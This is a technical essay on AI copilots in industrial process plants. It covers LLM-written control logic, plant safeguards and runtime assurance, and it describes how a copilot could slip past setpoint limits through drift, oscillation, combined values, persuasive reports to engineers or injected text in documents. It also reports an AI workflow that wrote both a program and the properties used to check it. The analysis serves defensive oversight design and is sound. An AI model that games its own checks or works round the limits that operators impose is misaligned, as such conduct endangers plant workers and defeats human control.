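In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each program and a hidden reference program on identical inputs and compared all outputs after every scan. They tested eight models, each with four methods, from a single prompt to longer workflows with compiler feedback.

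*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a model compile, run and repair its code before delivering it, and tests the tool with seven models on two sets of tasks. In the first set, the models wrote separate functions, which a formal verifier checked. In the second, they wrote plant sections that had to work inside an existing project, and were scored on how closely the sections' outputs matched a reference.

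*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to simulated factory machines, whose sensors responded to what the programs did. A program passed only if the machines finished the job on time and in the right order.

| Test | Tasks | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all models and methods | 301 | 84% | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 301 | 97% | 84% |
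| Tu and colleagues, separate functions, average | 117 | 99% | 73% |
| Tu and colleagues, existing projects, average | 65 | 89% | score of 52 out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5, easy and medium | 70 | no rate given | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5, hard | 30 | no rate given | 25% |

Whether a program compiles is a poor guide to how it behaves. With GPT-5.5, all of Tu and colleagues' project programs compiled, but their average score for matching outputs was 65. The pass mark for separate functions was also low for safety purposes. A program passed if the verifier confirmed at least 80% of its required properties, so a program for the vessel could pass with a broken agitator interlock.

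In Chen and colleagues' single-prompt runs, 87% of programs passed when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% passed when it had more than 80. The median reference program had only 29 lines.

Kim and colleagues' hard tasks involved independent jobs that shared equipment. Depending on the type of task, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 32% or 65% of the hard cases that ran. A typical error is waiting a fixed time for a gripper to close and then lifting, without checking that it is holding the workpiece. On the vessel, the equivalent would be opening the steam valve 30 seconds after starting the agitator, whether or not it was turning. Kim and colleagues did not check the simulated machines against measurements, and the machines are simpler than real ones, so the rates may not apply to a chemical plant.

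For distributed control systems, the closest evidence comes from ABB. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to turn written plant descriptions into function block diagrams, the graphical logic that many process plants use. They tested it on 65 sections from ten invented but realistic plants. GPT-5 got 98.6% of the connections in the main control schemes right and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. For the other five, it missed a specified value or made one up.

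The 98.6% figure excludes what Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic", the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false expressions between the main blocks. Glue logic makes up much of an interlock. They also estimate that the tool saves 94 to 96% of construction time, excluding review, which they estimate takes a median of 43 minutes per section. When review time is counted both with and without the tool, the saving falls to between 63 and 72%. This saving is still large, but it disappears if the plant skips the review to save more time.

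Most of the best results came from GPT-5.5, and newer models will probably score higher. Even at a 99% pass rate, a plant that accepted weekly changes would get a bad program about every two years. None of these tests loaded a program into a controller already running a process, so they don't cover the faults that occur at switchover.

### What takes the place of limits

Plants have six main safeguards for new logic:

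| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readable comparison of old and new logic | edits nobody asked for, such as a missing interlock | an intended edit whose effects the reviewer misjudges |
| Test on a simulated controller | wrong behaviour in the situations tested | other situations, and differences between simulation and plant |
| Formal verification | violations of a stated property, however rare | anything nobody stated |
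| Signed program | changes made after approval | a bad program that someone approved |
| Separate download rights | a copilot loading its own draft | an engineer loading the draft unread |
| Tested way back | a fault that someone notices in time | harm already done |

Before a download, CODESYS lists the changed interfaces, the affected variables and every part of the program with new code. Panasonic's programming software shows new and deleted variables and warns about some that won't get their initial values. That warning also helps with switchover faults. The new program should be compared with the program in the controller, because the project file may not match it after a failed download or a power cut.

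A reviewer can check ten changed lines far better than a thousand. If a copilot rewrites a whole module to add one message, comparing the new version with the old becomes nearly useless, so a plant should reject such a draft even if it works.

**Simulation.** How often a test checks the outputs matters as much as which cases it runs. Of 157 faulty programs that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 98 ended with the right outputs and were wrong only earlier in the run. Checking every fifth scan still missed 34. On the vessel, a test that checks only the final outputs could miss a steam valve that opens for two seconds while the agitator is stopped.

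A test that starts with an empty controller can't show whether a download will reset a setpoint. Engineers should load the old program into the simulated controller, copy in the plant's present values and then do the same kind of download they plan for the real controller.

A formal verifier tries to prove that a program can never break a stated rule, or property, for example that the steam valve never opens while the agitator is stopped. A controller's memory is finite, so software could in principle check every state, but fifty 32-bit values alone have 2^1600 combinations. Verifiers therefore have to simplify the problem, and they don't always reach an answer. In a separate check of programs from Tu and colleagues' tool, 32 programs used a common type of timer, and the results were inconclusive for all 174 of their properties.

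The stated rules can also be wrong. Engineers who audited the 117 function tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the answer keys of 43. Kim and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an AI workflow wrote both a program and the properties for checking it. The program and the properties both required a receiver to confirm that it had a workpiece before the gripper released it, but the receiver could only get the workpiece after the gripper released it. The program therefore passed the check and then waited forever. Someone other than the copilot should write the properties, using the plant's safety studies rather than the copilot's summary of them.

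**Signatures.** A digital signature proves that a program is the one an engineer approved. It works only if the controller refuses unsigned programs and the copilot can't use the signing key. Similarly, during drafting, Tu and colleagues' tool cancels all earlier test results after any edit and requires the delivered file to match the one that last compiled. A plant should also cancel approvals after any edit, since changing even one word can invalidate the whole review.

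DeltaV has separate locks for downloading, for uploading (copying running values back into the project) and for changing the configuration database. Dusing, in *Operator Functionality Control*, wanted to let operators upload but not download or edit, and found that uploading also requires the right to change the database. A copilot that writes drafts needs none of these rights if it works on a copy of the project. If it works in the real database, an engineer who later downloads the same module for another reason could unknowingly load the copilot's unreviewed edit, even though the copilot has no download permission.

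Restoring the old program requires another download, which carries the same risk of resetting values, so the backup must include the plant's current settings. Siemens' *Reading data blocks and FBs from the SIMATIC station* recommends backing up a PCS 7 project just after reading these settings back from the controller. Engineers should test the restore on the simulated controller first, especially if the new program uses steps that the old one doesn't have. If a batch is halfway through such a step, the old program may have no valid point at which to resume.

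If a plant can adopt only some of these measures, it should start with separate download rights and a short, readable comparison. Both cost little and ensure that a person checks the draft before it reaches the process. The plant should also formally verify the agitator interlock and similar rules, because they are few, easy to state and too important to rely on a reviewer noticing every error.

### The Siemens agent for PCS 7

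In November 2026, Siemens introduced its newest engineering agent, the Eigen Engineering Agent for Process Industries, which works with PCS 7 version 10 and later (Siemens, 2026). The agent drafts control logic but leaves the download to people.

The first is working on the charts that hold a plant's control logic. The agent answers questions such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic, finds missing connections and inconsistent settings, and helps create new charts. The second is turning engineering lists into control modules. For each sensor, valve or pump, the agent picks a template from the project's library, creates a chart and fills in values such as alarm limits and units. When engineers upload a newer list, it proposes changes only where the data differ.

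According to Siemens, the agent works in the engineering environment, apart from the running plant, and engineers decide what moves to production through their usual tests and approvals. In terms of write authority, it is a drafting tool. Siemens doesn't explain in its announcement how permissions enforce this, so a plant should make sure the agent's account can't download logic to controllers.

The agent also checks its modules against the engineering data and the customer's standards before anyone applies them. This check catches copying errors but not errors in the list. If the list wrongly gives the vessel's high alarm as 97 °C, the chart will also show 97 °C and match the data. Siemens initially estimates time savings of 20 to 60% for some tasks, and it would be worth using some of that time to check the lists.

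Siemens markets the factory version, which came out in April 2026, more boldly. A later Siemens release (2026) says it takes AI "beyond on-screen suggestions to action in the physical world", but the tasks it names are still engineering work, such as writing control software and configuring the system. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* adds that the agent creates test routines and corrects its own code, while engineers review the output. Neither text says whether the factory version can start a download, so buyers should ask.

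## Whether enforced limits make an untrusted tool safe

Limits in the control system can bound a setpoint well and a tuning constant roughly, but they can't bound a new program. Some advocates of industrial AI claim that limits can do more. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), a technical brief from an industry group called the Digital Twin Consortium, argues that AI agents that follow its ten laws are safe enough for limited autonomy in dangerous plants, because safety is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted".

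The claim that limits can replace trust rests on five premises:

1. Every write passes the limits.
2. The tool can't change the limits.
3. Any value within the limits is tolerable, alone, in combination with other values and in sequence.
4. The measurements are true.
5. If the tool stops, the plant falls back to sound control.

Therefore the tool need not be trusted.

An untrusted tool may make mistakes, or an intruder may control it. Each premise has to hold for the worst request the copilot's account can make, and a record of sensible requests doesn't show that it does.

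### Every write passes the limits

Setpoint limits are not always enforced. In remote cascade, many controllers do not apply their own setpoint limits unless an engineer has selected an option to do so. Values can also reach a controller by a route that bypasses the limit check, such as an import from the master alarm database.

Engineers can check whether the limits hold by listing every route the copilot's account can use to write to the controller and sending an out-of-range value down each one, in every mode the controller allows. They should repeat the test after each control-logic download, because the new program may leave out a limit.

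*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a sound arrangement for letting a language model run a machine that coats mirrors. The model contains no safety logic. The control application enforces the limits and rejects any call above the agent's permitted tier before it reaches the hardware. But nobody had tested these limits against deliberate attacks. Ordinary test writes show that a limit stops mistakes, but an intruder may look for a route the engineers didn't list, so a plant also needs a separate security test.

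Limits on a copilot's writes don't cover its advice. If an operator follows a copilot's advice to open the heated vessel's steam valve to 49% in manual, the write comes from the operator's account, so the copilot's limits don't apply and the vessel trips.

### The tool can't change the limits

A copilot that can write limit parameters can raise a limit and then exceed the old value. Requiring a separate permission, which the copilot lacks, to change limits prevents this for setpoints, and for tuning if each constant has a fixed range. It doesn't help if the copilot can change control logic, because new logic can bypass any limits except those enforced by other equipment.

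A copilot that can't change its own limits can still influence the engineers who can. Suppose it reports every month that a temperature limit, initially 88 °C, is reducing production, and an engineer raises the limit by half a degree each time. After a year the limit is 94 °C, and every change went through a review. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would forbid an agent's learning process to alter safety constraints, but that rule doesn't cover a persuasive report. Engineers should therefore widen a limit only on the basis of evidence that the copilot didn't select.

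### Values that are safe one at a time

In a hypothetical cooled reactor where the feed reacts completely, the heat release in kilowatts equals the feed rate in tonnes an hour times the feed concentration in percent. The feed setpoint is limited to 10 t/h and the concentration setpoint to 20%, and the cooling can remove 150 kW. With both setpoints at their limits, the reaction releases 200 kW, which is more than the cooling can remove.

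If a copilot sets both the feed rate and the feed concentration to their maximum, the reaction releases 200 kW, which is 50 kW more than the cooling can remove. In a reactor holding two tonnes of a liquid similar to water, that excess raises the temperature by about 1 °C every three minutes until something cuts the feed. Each limit could still have passed a reasonable check on its own, because the maximum feed releases only 120 kW at a normal concentration of 12%, and the maximum concentration releases only 140 kW at a normal feed of 7 t/h.

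Engineers can tighten one of the limits or have the controller limit the product of the two values. This table gives the highest feed each rule allows and the heat it releases:

| Rule | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 10 t/h, 100 kW | 10 t/h, 150 kW | 10 t/h, 200 kW |
| Feed limited to 7.5 t/h | 7.5 t/h, 75 kW | 7.5 t/h, 113 kW | 7.5 t/h, 150 kW |
| Concentration limited to 15% | 10 t/h, 100 kW | 10 t/h, 150 kW | not allowed |
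| Product limited to 150 kW | 10 t/h, 100 kW | 10 t/h, 150 kW | 7.5 t/h, 150 kW |

Limiting the feed cuts production by a quarter whenever the concentration is 15% or lower. Limiting the concentration has no drawback until a stronger feed arrives, which the plant then has to dilute or turn away. The combined constraint reduces the feed only when the cooling requires it.

It takes a few lines in the controller:

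```
c = highest of: concentration setpoint, measured concentration, 1
if the analyser has failed: c = 20
feed limit = lower of: 10, cooling capacity / c
feed setpoint = lower of: requested feed, feed limit
```

Basing the limit on the higher of the setpoint and the measurement compensates for a slow analyser. Suppose the copilot raises the concentration from 10 to 20% and the analyser takes ten minutes to respond. A limit based on the measurement alone would allow the full feed, and 200 kW, during those ten minutes. When the copilot lowers the concentration, the old reading keeps the feed limited until the analyser shows the lower concentration.

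Cooling capacity also varies. If warm cooling water reduces it to 120 kW in summer, the safe feed at 20% is 6 t/h, and even a limit of 7.5 t/h is too high. The controller should calculate the capacity from the water's flow and temperature and subtract a margin.

Finding the dangerous combinations of setpoints is harder than enforcing a constraint on them. Six setpoints form 15 pairs and 20 form 190, not counting larger groups. If the heat release, or another quantity of concern, only rises or only falls as each setpoint increases, the worst case has every setpoint at one of its two limits. Engineers can then simulate just the combinations of limits, although this covers only steady conditions. Six setpoints have 64 such combinations and 20 have more than a million, which is a strong reason to let a copilot change only a few setpoints.

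### Slow drift

A plant that meets every constraint now may be unable to meet them later, according to the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). A series of small moves that each look harmless can cause this.

Rosenthal found this on the simulated distillation column, where a language model set purity targets for two products every five minutes. The check applied nine constraints over a 30-minute horizon.

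At one operating point, the feed rose by 20%. Without the check, the model took the disturbed readings as its new target in six of ten runs. In one run, the lighter component reached 69% of the bottom product, when it should have been 1%.

Even with the check in place, the early steps of the drift passed all nine constraints, because the column would stay within its limits for the next half hour. The check intervened only when the impurity was about to exceed 3%, and then held the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. In the worst runs the accumulated error fell from 11.5 to 0.8, but none of the runs examined returned to the original target within the hour.

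Adding one line to the prompt to tell the model how to interpret its goal stopped the drift in all ten runs. So the check limited the damage, but whether there was any depended on the model's behaviour. The test also favoured the check, which ran its predictions on a copy of the same simulated column, whereas a real plant's model would be less accurate.

On the heated vessel, a cumulative limit that counts from the last setpoint an operator entered would stop this kind of drift sooner. After a refusal, the guard should restore that setpoint, not the copilot's last accepted one. The return should be gradual, because a sudden one can be unsafe too. In an earlier set of Rosenthal's runs, the check blocked seven attempts by the model to return to the original target.

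### Repeated reversals

A copilot can also do harm by repeatedly moving a setpoint up and down. Suppose the heated vessel's temperature controller has a gain of 2% per °C, an integral time of 10 minutes and no derivative term, and the copilot switches the setpoint between 82 and 88 °C every six minutes. Each change arrives while the loop is still responding to the previous one, and the swings build up until the liquid moves between about 79.6 and 90.4 °C.

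Every setpoint is within the permitted range, but the liquid exceeds the 90 °C integrity limit on each swing. After a single move from 82 to 88 °C, the liquid would peak at 89.8 °C. With the present gain of 1% per °C, it would stay between the two setpoints.

A waiting time between writes, like the one in Joo and Kim's guard, prevents the build-up. On the vessel, 30 minutes is long enough for one swing to die out before the next write. Smaller steps also reduce the overshoot. The right wait depends on the tuning, so a plant that lets a copilot change both setpoints and tuning has to check the two together.

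### Limits that are wrong at start-up

An engineer might restrict the vessel's steam demand to between 400 and 800 kg/h to limit the effects of bad tuning. The lower limit is harmless in normal operation, because the vessel would cool to 65 °C at 400 kg/h.

Before the feed starts, nothing carries heat out of the full vessel, so the minimum steam flow heats the liquid by 4 °C a minute even when temperature control requires no steam. The liquid goes from 85 °C to the trip temperature in about three minutes, and the operator has 90 seconds to respond after the high alarm instead of six minutes.

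Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's manifesto calls for operating envelopes that depend on the plant's state. On the vessel, the controller could remove the lower limit on steam flow whenever the measured feed is below a set rate. The copilot must not be able to write that measurement or declare which state the plant is in.

A simpler rule is to withhold write access until the vessel has run steadily for an hour. Operators lose some help at a busy time, but this is the better choice for most plants because engineers usually have far less data on start-ups than on normal running.

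### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, a more general way to handle sequences, lets an unproven controller act only while a simpler, proven one could still take over and keep the plant safe.

The oldest well-known form of enforced limit is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old design for high-assurance process control. A monitor watches the plant and switches to a backup controller when the plant nears an unsafe state. Engineers have certified in advance that the backup keeps the plant within a safe region.

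The region from which a system can be kept safe is smaller than the region inside the limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't brake in time.

The heated vessel can get into the same position. Its thermometer shows the effect of a steam change two minutes late. If the steam has been steady and the reading is rising by r °C a minute, the reading will climb another 2r after the steam shuts off. The plant can avoid a trip only if

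T + 2r ≤ 98

where T is the present reading. Before the feed starts, with the temperature rising by 4 °C a minute, the highest recoverable reading is 90 °C. At 91 °C no alarm has sounded, but the trip is already unavoidable.

When engineers can't write down the safe region as a formula, they can have the monitor simulate the rescue, as in one of the algorithms from Hobbs and colleagues:

```
predict the plant's state one step after the requested write
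simulate the backup controller from that state
if the plant stays within its limits and ends in a known safe state:
    allow the write
else:
    switch to the backup controller
```

A safety filter is less abrupt because it replaces an unsafe request with the nearest safe one. The reactor's combined constraint is a very simple safety filter, since it would change a request for 10 t/h at 20% to 7.5 t/h. A reference governor is a safety filter that adjusts the setpoint ahead of an existing controller, and it is the type that suits a copilot best.

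Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the drawbacks of Simplex and safety filters. Simplex can only allow states from which the backup controller is certified to recover, while safety filters can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues instead associate chatter with the abrupt switching in Simplex and expect filters to act smoothly. Chatter wears out valves, so a plant should test for it whichever method it uses.

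Enforced limits have worked in aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn, and the jet went into a dive. An automatic system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This success may not carry over to plant control, because engineers understand how an F-16 moves much better than how a reactor behaves after six months of fouling.

A process plant would need a model that supplies three things:

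- the present state, including anything no instrument measures, such as unreacted material in a reactor
- the response to the backup controller, with its delays
- the largest disturbance the backup has to overcome.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the vessel's delay has grown from two minutes to four, the highest recoverable reading at 4 °C a minute is 82 °C, but the monitor still accepts readings up to 90 °C. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves that its filter keeps a system within its constraints as long as disturbances don't exceed an assumed size. If an engineer sets that size too low, the guarantee is false, but setting it too high makes the filter block normal operation.

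Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?" and warn that runtime assurance adds cost, complexity and new ways to attack the system. They advise against it where a simple controller is enough. For the reactor, four lines of control logic are easier to verify than a simulation that runs every minute. A plant that adds a predictive check should keep its fixed limits in place beneath it.

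### The measurements are true

A fault the copilot didn't cause can have the same effect as the −5 °C correction. If the vessel's thermometer reads low, the liquid runs too hot even with every limit in force.

More elaborate limits rely on more instruments. Suppose the concentration setpoint is 15%, but a faulty blending valve raises the reactor's concentration to 20% while the analyser is stuck at 15%. The combined constraint still allows 10 t/h, which releases 200 kW. A fixed feed limit of 7.5 t/h would have kept the heat to 150 kW without needing the analyser, though it loses production every day.

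Other instruments can often reveal the error. At a steady temperature, the heat removed by the cooling water should match the feed times the concentration. With a feed of 7 t/h and an analyser reading of 10%, the water should remove 70 kW. If it removes 105 kW, the true concentration is nearer 15%. CISA also recommends using alternative sensors to check an AI's output and to decide when a person should step in.

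Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that keep a runtime assurance system from acting on failed or outdated signals. In the F-16, the automatic recovery stays off if a system it relies on has failed, and the pilot flies the aircraft. The same rule would be a mistake in a plant if the guard switched off while the copilot kept writing. When a measurement that a limit depends on fails, the copilot should lose its write access and the controller should use a fixed, conservative limit.

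### The plant falls back to sound control

If the copilot stops, the controller can shed to a local mode. Whether this is safe depends on what changes the copilot has left in place.

Suppose a copilot plans to raise the reactor's concentration from 15 to 20% and then cut the feed from 10 to 7.5 t/h. If it crashes between the two writes, the local controllers hold 10 t/h at 20%, as instructed, and the reactor overheats. The combined constraint prevents this because the controller itself reduces the feed. Sending both changes as one request, which the guard accepts or refuses as a whole, also prevents it.

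Planning software needs its own fallback for when it finds no safe action. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose responses to plant faults. Software checks each plan against interlocks and operating envelopes, and checks that the process can follow it. If no plan passes, the system uses a safety fallback.

Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley list five levels for falling back:

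1. normal operation by the agent
2. less autonomy with more human oversight
3. rule-based automation
4. manual operation with advice from the agent
5. fully manual operation.

The last two need operators who can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. A plant can test whether its operators still have them by switching the copilot off without notice, sometimes with its setpoints at their permitted extremes, and by occasionally having operators run the process manually.

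### How much trust is still necessary

When a guard blocks most bad requests but not all of them, safety still depends partly on how many the copilot makes. For example, a guard that misses one bad request in 1,000 would let one through every 1,000 years on average if the copilot made one a year, but every 100 days if it made ten a day.

Even this estimate assumes that bad requests arrive at random, but an intruder looks for the ones the guard will miss. The intruder may not need to break into the copilot's computer. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that manipulated text can redirect a language model that reads plant documents. Limits therefore have to hold against a hostile copilot even if the vendor is honest and the model has behaved well for years.

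The five premises can nearly hold for a short list of setpoints whose combinations and sequences engineers have checked. The main effects of a mistake are then lost production and some loss of safety margin. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and can't fully replace that confidence. The argument is weaker for tuning, where the limits depend on a process model, and it fails for writes that change alarms, limits or the program.

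### Four positions on authority

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. The guidance is voluntary and does not ban such control. CISA also considers AI that updates control logic, and suggests safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state as points where a person intervenes. A plant could follow this advice and still let a copilot make small setpoint changes on its own.

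Ford wants authority to grow in steps, each supplying evidence for the next. An early step is an assistant that warns operators, like one at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur that Honeywell says predicted alarms up to ten minutes ahead. Ford places the Borouge pilot furthest along. He also wants explicit rules on what the AI may execute and when people or existing automation take precedence. He doesn't say how much good performance is enough to justify the next step. Ford works for Honeywell, which sells such systems.

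LNS Research would let an agent act alone only when the plant is in a safe state that the agent's training data cover. It would treat every state as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In an unsafe state, even a well-trained agent could only record its recommendations. Plant staff can't measure what the training data cover, but the range of conditions in which they have tested the copilot is a workable substitute.

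Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley use the same four combinations of safe or unsafe and trained or untrained, but add that an agent may only plan and request actions, and a separate layer must validate each one before the control system carries it out. Their companion article, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, lists five questions that a company should be able to answer with yes before it lets an agent act alone. One is whether the system's design enforces the plant's constraints. The article notes that these opinions are van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's own and not necessarily the consortium's.

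The fault-tolerant control tutorial sounds even stricter because it says a language model should never hold execution authority, but the difference may be small in practice. If software automatically carries out every request that passes its checks, the model has write authority over everything the checks accept, no matter which program sends the final command.

All four positions accept limits and some form of fallback. They differ most on whether a person must approve ordinary writes and on what counts as evidence. For example, if a copilot had performed well for two years but its account let it change its own limits, Ford's approach could favour giving it more authority, while van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's rules would have barred it from the start.

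Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley are right to put structure first, because a tested limit still works after the vendor updates the model, when the track record of the old version no longer applies. CISA's preference for human approval makes most sense for rare writes with serious consequences. A copilot that moves one setpoint every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and an operator would soon approve the changes without checking them.

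### Evidence for widening and withdrawing authority

CISA recommends testing AI on purpose-built test equipment first, then on realistic systems with real control hardware, and only then in production. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley add a shadow mode, in which new behaviour runs alongside the plant without affecting it. They also ask for at least 15 days of continuous autonomous operation on site. The operations, safety and plant managers must all approve an increase in autonomy.

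A fifteen-day trial is too short to reveal rare mistakes. At one write an hour, it covers 360 writes. Even if all of them are good, the true rate of bad writes could still be as high as about 3 in 360, at 95% confidence, or about 73 bad writes a year. Showing a rate below one a year would take about three years with no bad writes. The trial might also include no start-up and no change of feed.

Deliberate tests produce evidence faster. Before a plant widens a copilot's authority, it should have evidence that:

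- the limits hold for the worst permitted combinations and sequences, in every plant state where the copilot may write
- the copilot performed well in shadow mode through real feed changes and in replays of past upsets
- the guard's refusals are rare, and engineers can explain them
- the fallback worked when someone switched the copilot off.

Each increase in write authority should add one setpoint or slightly widen a range, so that engineers can trace any new problem to the change. Good results with setpoints are weak evidence that the copilot can safely change alarms or logic.

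Withdrawal should need less proof:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| a write gets past a limit, even harmlessly | withdraw all write access until engineers find the cause |
| a measurement behind a limit fails | automatically withdraw access to the setpoints it affects |
| the plant leaves the tested conditions | automatically withdraw write access |
| refusals exceed an agreed rate | require approval of every write |
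| the copilot's reports disagree with the guard's log | require approval of every write |
| someone changes the model or its prompt | return to shadow mode |

CISA calls for thresholds at which a plant goes back to non-AI systems. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would put new model versions and prompt changes through management of change, with a plan for restoring the old version.

A high refusal rate can result from where the check's limits are set rather than from the copilot's errors. Of the 590 interventions by Rosenthal's check, 534 occurred because the 99% purity target sat exactly on one of the check's limits and normal control settled slightly above it. In 221 cases the check blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point it rejected the plant's own target at the first step and ended all 50 runs. When a target sits on a limit, engineers should move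 it slightly inside before they judge the copilot by its refusals.
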